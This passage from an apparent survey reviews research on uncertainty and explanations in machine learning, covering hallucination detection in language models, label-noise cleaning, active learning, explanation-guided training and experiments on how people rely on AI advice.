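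They also report that explanations are more faithful when uncertainty is low. Removing the features that SHAP ranked highest changed the prediction much more in the least uncertain cases than in the most uncertain ones. Part of that difference may arise simply because a very confident prediction can drop by more, regardless of how good the explanation is. Removing random features from both groups would separate the two effects.

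In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty is high, they reject the explanation. Otherwise, they show a counterfactual when aleatoric uncertainty is high and a feature attribution when it is low. They reason that where classes overlap, a small change can alter the prediction, so a counterfactual will be close by and easy to understand.

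On ten datasets, higher values of one measure of aleatoric uncertainty predicted closer counterfactuals, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. But this measure uses the labels of the nearest training examples, and the counterfactual is the nearest training example with a different label, so the two are bound to be related. With the standard entropy measure from an ensemble, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to 0.30. The illustrations of the rejection rule are mainly single cases, such as a glass sample far from all the training data.

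Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, build uncertainty into an existing explanation method, which picks out the image regions that matter most to a prediction. They report that the quality scores of such methods fall by up to 40% on unfamiliar images. Their version favors regions where the network's response stays stable under small random changes to its weights, and they report that this reduces the drop.

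All these filters change what the user sees but not the model's predictions. They also withhold explanations for uncertain cases, where a doctor probably needs the most help. Zhu and colleagues would tell the user that the model lacks training on such cases. This simple message may be more useful than a heat map that changes with even slight noise.

### How language models recognise what they know

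Because the same word can matter in one question and not in the next, researchers have looked for the source of a language model's uncertainty inside the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. They asked the models about films, cities, songs and athletes, and sorted the names by whether the model could recall facts about them. Some features were active mainly for names the model knew, and others mainly for names it didn't.

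They then altered these features while the model was responding. When they strengthened an "unknown name" feature, the model declined to answer, even about people it had information about. When they strengthened a "known name" feature, it invented details about people it lacked information about. So these features help determine whether the model answers or declines.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch this default off. The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. Suppressing the "known answer" features made it decline instead.

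This explanation is more specific than a heat map because it identifies why the model answered when it should have declined. But neither experiment showed that altering the features reduces false answers overall. Anthropic corrected individual examples, and strengthening Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown name" feature suppressed right answers as well as wrong ones.

Later work has reduced false answers by reading a model's internal activity instead of raising or lowering it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Oscar Obeso and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Stopping the model whenever a probe gives a warning reduces false claims but also loses some true ones.

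In *Features as Rewards* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire went further by using probes during training to reward a Gemma 3 model for correcting or withdrawing doubtful claims. With the probes also running while it answered, the trained model was 58% less likely to make false claims than the original. In both projects, software uses the probe's output as a score, so the improvement does not depend on anyone reading an explanation of why the model was uncertain.

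## Experiments that change the data or the training

Most of the explanations described so far leave the model unchanged. Researchers can test their value more directly by using an uncertainty measure or an explanation to change the data or the training, then checking whether the retrained model makes fewer errors on unfamiliar or altered inputs. A gain is weak evidence unless they also train a second model with the same amount of data and training but without that information, because a smaller dataset or an extra penalty may help for other reasons. Studies that change the dataset usually include this comparison, but studies that constrain a model's explanations often don't. In one well-known study of constrained explanations, the gain remained when researchers replaced the explanations with random numbers.

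### Training on the spread of human labels

Most image collections store one label per image, so a blurred photograph that 40 people call a cat and 10 call a dog goes into training as a cat. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, kept the disagreement. They collected 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 50 per image, and trained networks to match the proportions. For the blurred photograph, the training error is

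−(0.8 log p(cat) + 0.2 log p(dog))

If 80% of people label an image as a cat and 20% as a dog, and the network is trained on those proportions, its error is lowest when it predicts the same split. Ordinary training uses only the single label "cat", so the error is lowest when the network gives cat 100%, which pushes it to be more confident than people are.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on 9,000 of these images at a time, once with the spread of human labels and once with single labels. Training on the spread raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images from 83.5% to 84.5%. On images that differed more from the training set, where a zebra counts as a horse and a gazelle as a deer, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks also became far less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones. That should help a system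 decide when to abstain, although the study did not test this.

Any softening of the labels might have had the same effect. To check, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on 50,000 ordinary labels and trained them further in several ways. One alternative, mixup, blends pairs of images along with their labels. Another gives every cat photograph the average distribution of people's labels for cats. This preserves the fact that people confuse cats with dogs but discards how they labeled each photograph, so it works much like a scrambled explanation.

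The table shows the cross-entropy of five of the networks on newly collected photographs. Cross-entropy is high when a network gives the right class a low probability. For the last column, each time the software showed the network an image, it drew one label at random from the labels people had given that image.

| Network | Single labels | Mixup | Average spread for the class | Spread for each image | Label drawn from the spread |
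|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (preact) | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| VGG | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| DenseNet | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| PyramidNet | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| ResNeXt | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Peterson and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from matching human uncertainty, not from soft labels in general. This is right for predicting how people will disagree about an image, where the individual spreads clearly did best. It is doubtful for new photographs, where the class averages and the individual spreads have mean scores of 0.42 and 0.41, so nearly all of the improvement came from knowing which classes people confuse. Knowing which photographs confused them helped further only when the software drew labels at random, and random drawing also adds noise to training.

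The gains under attack were also small. Under a one-step attack, accuracy averaged about 25% across the eight networks after training on the spread of human labels and 21% after training on single labels. A stronger attack, which repeats the step many times, reduced these figures to 1% and 0%.

Collecting fifty judgments per image would be expensive for a large collection. In 2022, Katherine Collins and colleagues got similar results with far fewer annotators by asking each one for probabilities instead of a single choice. Software is so far a poor substitute for human annotators. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the CIFAR-10 labels an algorithm flagged as errors did not match those that people found doubtful.

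### Choosing examples by how the model learns them

A developer who has only one label per example can still track how the model learns each example. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that a language model gave to each example's assigned label after each pass through the training data. They called the average of these probabilities the example's confidence and their standard deviation its variability. If the probabilities after five passes are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, confidence is 0.5 and variability is about 0.29. An example whose probability stays near 0.1 has low confidence and low variability, and its label may well be wrong.

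Swayamdipta and colleagues call the highly variable examples "ambiguous", meaning ambiguous to the model. Human annotators disagreed more on examples where the model's confidence was low, and once confidence was known, variability added little information about their disagreement. Variability is therefore closer to epistemic uncertainty.

They then trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on a third of the data, chosen in different ways. The table shows accuracy on two tasks. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two words fills a blank, and the unfamiliar test is an older set of similar puzzles. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question, and the unfamiliar test contains sentences that researchers added to mislead models.

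| Training data | WinoGrande, familiar | WinoGrande, unfamiliar | QNLI, familiar | QNLI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% | 92.7% | 78.3% |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9% | 87.2% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% | 93.8% | 83.9% |

The random third is the right control because it is the same size as the variable third. On QNLI, the variable third beat the random third by 5.6 points on the unfamiliar test and also beat the full dataset. Its 1.6-point advantage over the full dataset on the older puzzles is much weaker evidence, because that test has fewer than 300 questions and the gap is only four or five of them.

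Swayamdipta and colleagues also found that the variable examples alone are not enough. A model trained on the most variable 17% or less of WinoGrande did no better than chance, although models trained on random subsets of the same size did. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples brought the model above chance, but its accuracy on the unfamiliar test was lower than with larger variable subsets.

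A practical drawback of the method is that the developer must train on all the data before choosing a third of it. In a 2025 paper, Yupei Du, Albert Gatt and Dong Nguyen reduced this computation by using a smaller model to choose the examples for a larger one. The larger model was still more robust than with ordinary training, and the total computation for training fell by up to about half. The choice of examples evidently does not depend on the peculiarities of one model. The method also uses uncertainty automatically, since no one has to know why an example is hard.

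### Removing wrong labels

The low-confidence examples need a different remedy when their labels are wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to find them:

1. Split the data into parts, and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model judges labels it has learned.
2. For each class, average the probability the model gives to that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
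3. Flag an example if the probability of some other class reaches that class's threshold.
4. Remove the most suspicious examples and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose the model gives scans labelled "pneumonia" an average pneumonia probability of 70%. If it gives a scan labelled "no finding" a pneumonia probability of 85%, the software flags that scan because 85% is above the 70% threshold. Each class has its own threshold so that the software doesn't flag too many scans for a class on which the model is generally overconfident.

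Northcutt and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10 with deliberately corrupted labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, cleaning raised accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%. With 40% wrong, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 86.7%, but with 70% wrong it rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%. The method depends on a model that has learned roughly the right pattern despite the errors, so it may work poorly on collections such as CheXpert, where two radiologists rejected most of the pneumonia labels they checked.

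Cleaning data with natural errors gave smaller gains. On ImageNet, removing flagged images, up to a tenth of the training set, improved accuracy moderately and by more than removing the same number at random. A check of 500 flagged images found some kind of problem with only 58%. On Amazon reviews, cleaning raised accuracy at predicting star ratings from 84.4% to about 90% in one comparison, but Northcutt and colleagues had concentrated suspected errors in the training data, which raised the estimated error rate from less than 4% to 24%.

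None of these tests used data from a new source, so they show a gain in ordinary accuracy, not in robustness. There may be little to gain when a dataset has few errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues' software flagged only 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples, and retraining without suspected errors made no large difference in preliminary tests.

In a 2025 study, Nandan Thakur and colleagues used large language models to find passages that a training set wrongly marked as irrelevant to a query, relabelled them, and retrained the search models. Ranking quality rose by 0.7 to 1.4 points out of 100 on one collection of unfamiliar search tasks and by 1.7 to 1.8 points on another. These gains are modest, but they were measured on unfamiliar tasks, which are the right test of robustness.

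Wrong labels in test sets can also hide a real improvement or make a false one appear. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. Their software flagged possible errors, and crowd workers checked them. This method gave an error rate of about 6% for ImageNet, but experts then found problems with 16% of a sample of images the software had not flagged, which would bring the total close to 20%.

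Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images. On those images, the large network NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some reversal is expected, because a prediction that matches a wrong label cannot also match the corrected one. The result still shows that the larger networks reproduced more of the labelling errors. If a hospital's dataset is noisy, the model with the best test score may be the one that most closely reproduces the labelling software's errors.

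### Collecting data where the model is uncertain

Relabelling can correct wrong labels, but reducing epistemic uncertainty usually requires new data. The standard procedure, active learning, starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. The model scores the unlabelled examples by uncertainty, people label the most uncertain ones, and the developer retrains the model and repeats the process. The control is to label the same number of randomly chosen examples.

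In 2017, Yarin Gal and colleagues tested whether labelling the images a model is most uncertain about reduces the number of labels it needs. They used handwritten digits and estimated uncertainty with dropout. To reach 95% accuracy, the model needed 835 labelled images when they were selected at random, 355 when selected by total entropy, and 335 when selected by mutual information, which measures only epistemic uncertainty. Selecting uncertain images therefore saved more than half of the labels, but separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty saved only 20 more.

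Active learning has done worse on harder tasks. Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues reported in 2021 that it did no better than random selection at teaching models to answer questions about pictures, across five models and four datasets. The active learning methods kept choosing questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that require reading text in the picture or knowing facts from outside it. When they removed such questions from the pool, active learning needed fewer labels than random selection.

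This result is one of the better arguments for explaining uncertainty as well as measuring it. The uncertainty scores were high both for questions the model could learn from new data and for questions it could not learn, and only the first kind was worth labeling. However, Karamcheti and colleagues identified the unlearnable questions using data maps like Swayamdipta's, which require labels for every example, and a developer who is still deciding what to label would not yet have them.

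Active learning can also improve robustness when the original data leave the task unclear. If every bird of one species in the training set stands in front of water, the model cannot tell whether the label refers to the bird or the background. Alex Tamkin and colleagues showed in 2022 that large pretrained models tend to be uncertain about informative exceptions, such as birds with an unusual background. By choosing these examples to label, they needed up to five times fewer labels than with random selection. Models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse.

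Dataset Cartography reports a less encouraging result for training on a third of WinoGrande chosen by an ordinary uncertainty score. Accuracy on the familiar test was 75.7%, 2.4 points higher than with a random third. On the unfamiliar puzzles, it was 85.7%, compared with 85.6% for the random third. Selecting data by uncertainty can thus improve a model on familiar inputs without making it more robust.

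### Telling a model what to ignore

A developer who knows that the model uses a misleading clue can also forbid it to. In 2017, Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez published a method for this called *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the irrelevant features, and training adds a penalty for sensitivity to them:

total error = prediction error + λ × Σ (Aᵢ × gᵢ)²

Here Aᵢ is 1 for a feature the person has marked and 0 for the rest, gᵢ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to that feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has a gradient of 2 for the lung and 3 for a metal marker at the edge of an X-ray. If a radiologist marks only the metal marker as irrelevant, the penalty is 9λ. Reducing that gradient to 0.5 lowers the penalty to 0.25λ. The lung's gradient adds nothing to the penalty, so the model can stay sensitive to the lung.

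The researchers tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network relied on the patches and got little more than half of the test images right, while a network with the penalty regained almost all of the lost accuracy.

This is a large gain in robustness to distribution shift, and the method partly relies on an explanation, because the penalty acts on the gradient that many heat maps display. But it also needed a person to specify where the mask should go, which Ross and colleagues could do because they had placed the patches themselves.

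They also proposed a procedure for developers who have no mask. It trains a first model, penalises a second for using the same features, and continues in this way until accuracy collapses. Someone who knows the subject then chooses the model whose explanations make the most sense. This procedure relies more on explanations, but it depends on that person recognising a sensible one.

### Smoother and clearer gradients

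Penalising the gradient of every feature requires no mask. Ross and Doshi-Velez tried this in 2018 as a defence against adversarial examples. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, a small attack can raise the model's error by about

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

where each g is now the gradient of the error with respect to one pixel. For an image with 784 pixels, each with a gradient of 0.01, and ε = 0.1, the increase is 0.1 × 7.84 ≈ 0.78. Halving all the gradients halves it.

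In tests on digits and letters, the penalty made networks harder to fool and their gradients easier for people to interpret. The attacks were simple by later standards, and an attack that takes many steps can exploit curvature that the formula leaves out. The method only makes the function smoother, so it doesn't use explanations in any useful sense.

Adam Noack and colleagues (2021) and Ganz and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly to have gradients that people find clear. Noack and colleagues rewarded networks when their gradients pointed in the same direction as a set of clear heat maps, and also penalised large gradients. The networks became more robust to attacks on digits and CIFAR-10. But the target maps came from networks that already resisted attacks, so the new networks may have acquired their robustness from those earlier networks through the maps.

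Ganz and colleagues avoided that problem by taking their targets from other sources, including typical images of each class and a diffusion model. Their networks became substantially more robust without training on any adversarial examples, and networks whose gradients aligned better with the targets were more robust. This is good evidence that the direction of the gradients matters. However, the useful information in the targets is about what each class looks like, and it does not explain why the original network failed.

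A developer also can't tell from how the heat maps look whether such training has worked. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary network, a network trained on noisy images and a Bayesian network on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. Robust networks produced more plausible maps, but these were not generally better at identifying the pixels that mattered to the network.

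### Explanations that move with the object

If someone flips a photograph of a dog, the dog's part of the heat map should flip too. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, train networks to meet this condition. Their software divides an image into regions and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the region that most strengthens the prediction, until the chosen regions are enough to support it. It then flips or rotates the image and penalises the network unless the corresponding regions rank highest in the same order. The penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence, to avoid reinforcing bad reasons.

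The table compares several ways of continuing to train an image network. CGC is a 2022 method that makes ordinary gradient-based heat maps more consistent. ObjectNet contains photos of objects in unusual positions and settings. The corruption error measures mistakes on images with distortions such as noise and blur, so lower is better.

| Further training | ImageNet | Corruption error | ObjectNet | Sketches |
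|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.44% | 40.86 | 36.13% | 35.43% |
| Ordinary | 82.15% | 42.03 | 36.55% | 29.29% |
| CGC | 82.50% | 38.98 | 39.12% | 35.75% |
| Jiao and colleagues' method | 82.58% | 38.75 | 40.87% | 36.74% |
| Explanation-guided adversarial training | 78.78% | 50.61 | 36.69% | 30.56% |

The new method did best on all four tests. Ordinary further training is a useful control because it shows that more training alone did not help with corrupted images or sketches. The comparison is not quite fair, though. According to the appendix, ordinary training used a learning rate four times as high as the new method's, and a high rate can damage what a pretrained network has already learned.

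Jiao and colleagues argue that only faithful explanations can improve robustness, and that gradient-based heat maps are not faithful enough, but their own results cast doubt on this. CGC achieved more than 90% of the new method's reduction in corruption error relative to ordinary training. Yet in a separate test on 100 ImageNet classes, the stability of explanations was 0.13 with CGC, 0.14 with the original network and 0.27 with the new method. If networks can become more robust without more stable explanations, the penalty may be helping in some other way.

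One experiment suggests that the content of the guidance matters. When the researchers dropped the requirement about the order of regions, accuracy fell from 53.1% to 45.5% on noisy images and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on four other groups of distortions. They did not try a random order or random regions, which would show whether the right ones were necessary. The effect was also small on two other types of network, where accuracy on cropped, rotated or rescaled images rose by an average of 0.55 and 0.33 points. The preprint still contains drafting notes, including a reminder to verify the name of a metric, so its figures deserve some caution.

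Explanation-guided adversarial training, another method from 2026, trains a model on adversarial examples while also constraining its explanations. In this comparison, it had much higher corruption error than ordinary training. But none of these tests involved deliberate attacks, which adversarial training is meant to resist, and such training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### When random guidance works as well

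Researchers have run the missing control for models that answer questions about pictures. These models often ignore the picture. If most training questions about sport have the answer "tennis", a model can learn to say "tennis" whatever the picture shows. The VQA-CP test exposes this by changing how common each answer is between training and testing. An ordinary model scored 84.0% on its training data and 40.1% on the test.

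Two methods, HINT and SCR, use maps of where people looked in a picture to answer each question, and penalise the model for giving those regions too little weight. They raised the test score by roughly eight or nine points, and their developers took this as a sign that the models now used the right part of the picture.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!*, repeated the training with other guidance. They first directed the models to irrelevant regions, then gave each region a random importance between 0 and 1. The results were about as good as with human guidance, even when the random values changed on every pass through the data, so that no region was consistently marked as important.

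The penalty therefore helped through regularisation, meaning that it disrupted training enough to stop the model from memorising which answers were common. The improvement did not depend on which parts of the input the model used. Shrestha and colleagues got a similar improvement without human guidance, using a simple penalty that lowered the scores of all answers for a small share of the training questions. This is pattern B, in which a scrambled explanation helps as much as a real one.

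In 2021, Joseph Viviano and colleagues found something similar in medical images. They trained networks to ignore everything outside the regions experts had outlined. This often improved accuracy on shifted data, but the networks whose heat maps moved furthest towards the outlined regions did not reliably improve the most.

These results mean that a gain over ordinary training is not enough to credit the explanation, but they do not refute every study of constrained explanations. In the digits with grey patches, the mask covered the misleading clue exactly, whereas in VQA-CP the misleading clue was in the question and the guidance concerned the picture. The studies of datasets generally controlled for this better. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their selection with a random third of the data, Northcutt and colleagues compared theirs with random removal on ImageNet, and Peterson and colleagues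 replaced individual label spreads with class averages. Jiao and colleagues ran no equivalent control.

### Clues that nobody suspects

A developer can mask a misleading clue only after identifying it. Explanations might help with this, as when Wallace and colleagues' word scores revealed a model's reliance on "nobody". Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this possibility in 2022, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artefacts to the training images, such as a visible tag or a slight blur, and paired each with a particular label. After confirming that the models relied on the artefacts, they examined whether explanations would reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for.

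They tried three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, scores for human concepts, and rankings of influential training examples. None was reliable when the developer didn't already know the clue. Blur was especially hard to find because it has no location. A heat map for a model that relies on blur may highlight the bones in an X-ray, which would look normal to a radiologist. Concept scores test for blur only if the developer thinks to include it.

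Feature attributions also gave false alarms, in which the model seemed to rely on an artefact that it did not use. A developer who trusted such an attribution might penalise a harmless feature and leave the real cause in place. Data from another hospital can expose the problem even if nobody has guessed which feature the model relies on, because accuracy falls when that feature no longer correlates with the label. The fall gives the developer a reason to search for the cause. Explanations are more useful for checking a particular suspicion than for producing one.

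## Experiments with people who see uncertainty and explanations

A developer can change a model, but a radiologist who uses it can only accept or override its output. An uncertainty score or an explanation therefore prevents errors only if it improves that choice. Choosing well is usually called appropriate reliance, which *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

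People can come to trust a system more without getting better at judging when to rely on it. The table shows invented results for 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, of which the model gets 70 right. Because each diagnosis has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

| What users see | Correct advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | All advice accepted | Right decisions |
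|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 56 | 12 | 68 | 74 |
| Prediction and a persuasive explanation | 63 | 19 | 82 | 74 |
| Prediction and an informative explanation | 63 | 5 | 68 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation makes users accept 14 more outputs, but half of these are wrong, so the accuracy of their decisions stays the same. The informative explanation does not change how many outputs users accept, but they make 14 more correct decisions. The persuasive explanation would probably still score higher on a questionnaire about trust.

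When a model is much more accurate than its users, persuading them to follow its advice can look like a benefit. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several earlier studies with this problem. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with help from a model that scored 87%. Anything that made them accept more of the model's advice would have raised their accuracy, but the model would still have done better without them.

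People's feeling that they understand a system is no better a guide than their trust in it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict the outputs of a program that classifies text as positive or negative. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how well people predicted it. Making the program more random worsened people's predictions without making it feel less predictable.

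### Trust that follows confidence

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person from census data, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, each time making their own prediction and then choosing whether to switch to the model's. Half the workers also saw the model's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

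With the model's confidence score displayed, people switched to its prediction much more often when confidence was above 80%, whereas without the score they switched about equally often at all confidence levels. The score helped people trust the model when it was more likely to be right, but their final decisions were no more accurate. People working alone got 65% right and the model got 75%. Because the model was more accurate than people at every level of confidence, users who rightly distrusted an uncertain prediction had no better answer to replace it with.

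In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the score with a bar chart showing how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. People were no more selective about when they switched than with no information, and their accuracy did not improve. Only nine people took part, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The chart explained the prediction, not the uncertainty, and nobody saw it together with the score.

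### A score with and without an explanation

Bansal and colleagues made that comparison on a much larger scale. They recruited 1,626 online workers and chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. One group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for reviews and short written arguments for logic questions. After screening, each group had about 100 people.

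On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the table. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation helped people catch the model's errors.

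When the model's confidence was below its median, one version of the software also showed evidence for the second most likely answer, which came close to explaining the uncertainty. People then agreed less with uncertain recommendations, as the researchers had hoped, but made no fewer mistakes. Highlights that a researcher had picked by hand worked no better than the software's. Each group made about 5,000 decisions on each set of reviews, so these results are far stronger evidence than the result from nine people in the income experiment.

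*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of explaining uncertainty. In it, 208 online workers assessed eight factual claims with help from a language model, which was correct on half of them. Everyone saw the model's verdict and a certainty score, and could open the two documents it had used. One group got nothing more, a second also got reasons for the verdict, and a third got reasons for the certainty score, such as passages that contradicted each other. For each claim, people chose between using the model's verdict and asking for more research.

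| | Score only | Score and reasons for the verdict | Score and reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Average helpfulness rating (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the score alone, but neither significantly changed how they used the verdicts. Those who saw reasons for the uncertainty used wrong verdicts 3.4 percentage points less often than the score-only group, and correct ones 1.4 points less often. The experiment was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so a small benefit remains possible.

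The study's design also left little for explanations to add, since anyone could check a verdict by opening the documents. The explanations of uncertainty were hard to follow, and one participant called some of them contradictory and confusing. For example, one explanation concerned the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. It listed a match between "expended to" in a document and "invested in building" in the claim as one reason for the model's low certainty. A clearer account of the same conflicts might work better.

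### Sets of possible answers

A different way of showing uncertainty has improved decisions without any explanation. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that grows when the model is less sure. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying emotions in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Within each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often, and people could choose an answer outside the set.

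In all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three fixed answers. On emotions, for example, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for the other group. They also chose answers from the set about as often as the stated guarantee justified.

The sets varied with the model's uncertainty, but they were also shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. Either difference could have caused the improvement. With a less efficient method that raised the average size on emotions from 2.5 to 2.8, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People gained most from conformal sets with a single answer, so much of the benefit may come from clear advice on easy cases rather than warnings about hard ones.

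The model alone still beat people with conformal sets on emotions and names, though not on photographs. The benefit can also be unequal. Cresswell later pointed out that people improve most on groups with small sets, usually those on which the model is already accurate. If a hospital's model does worse on children, radiologists will get larger, less helpful sets for children. Raising coverage for children to match adults would make those sets even larger.

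Someone given a prediction set must also choose among the answers in it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is not fully defined. If a set contains pneumonia and fluid, for example, a doctor cannot tell from the set alone which is more likely.

### Arguments that readers can check

The best recent evidence for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The 80 participants each received ten LSAT questions with a model's answers, 60% of which were right. Each group of 20 saw either the answers alone or the answers with one kind of support.

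| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations made people accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones, as informative explanations should. The people who saw these explanations were the only group that did better than the model alone, but they still missed more than half of the model's errors.

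This result conflicts with that of Bansal and colleagues, who found no benefit from explanations of LSAT answers in groups of about 100. The quality of the explanations may account for the difference. Cohen and colleagues also tested the expert explanations from the earlier experiment, which are at most two sentences long, and these helped much less than the language model's. But their groups had only 20 people each, and their paper prints the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, which looks like a copying mistake. No group saw both the probabilities and an explanation, so the experiment shows that an explanation can help more than a score, but not how much it helps when added to a score.

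Explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer each puzzle three times. They got 37% right alone, 50% after seeing the model's answer, and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Only their confidence rose after the explanation. In a further experiment with 100 people, no kind of support significantly improved on the model's answer alone. People who saw written explanations corrected 16% of the model's errors, while people who saw probabilities corrected 38%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two groups saw answers from different models.

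Cohen and colleagues used the responses of people who had seen probabilities to calculate how accuracy would have changed if software had automatically accepted the model's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule still needs to be tested on new people and puzzles, because they only applied it to existing responses.

Readers can check a faulty argument about a logic question by comparing each step with the text, but a description of a visual pattern may be as hard to verify as the puzzle is to solve. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, is consistent with the idea that it matters whether people can check an explanation. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence only weakly predicted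 whether people switched.

### The wording and length of language models' answers

Language models can also signal confidence through their wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well readers recognize these signals. In the study, 301 people saw models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

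The researchers then varied the wording and length of the answers. Each answer began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure, or not sure. The longest explanations from one model had a median of 115 words, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People gave lower estimates when the model sounded unsure. They also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, although the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

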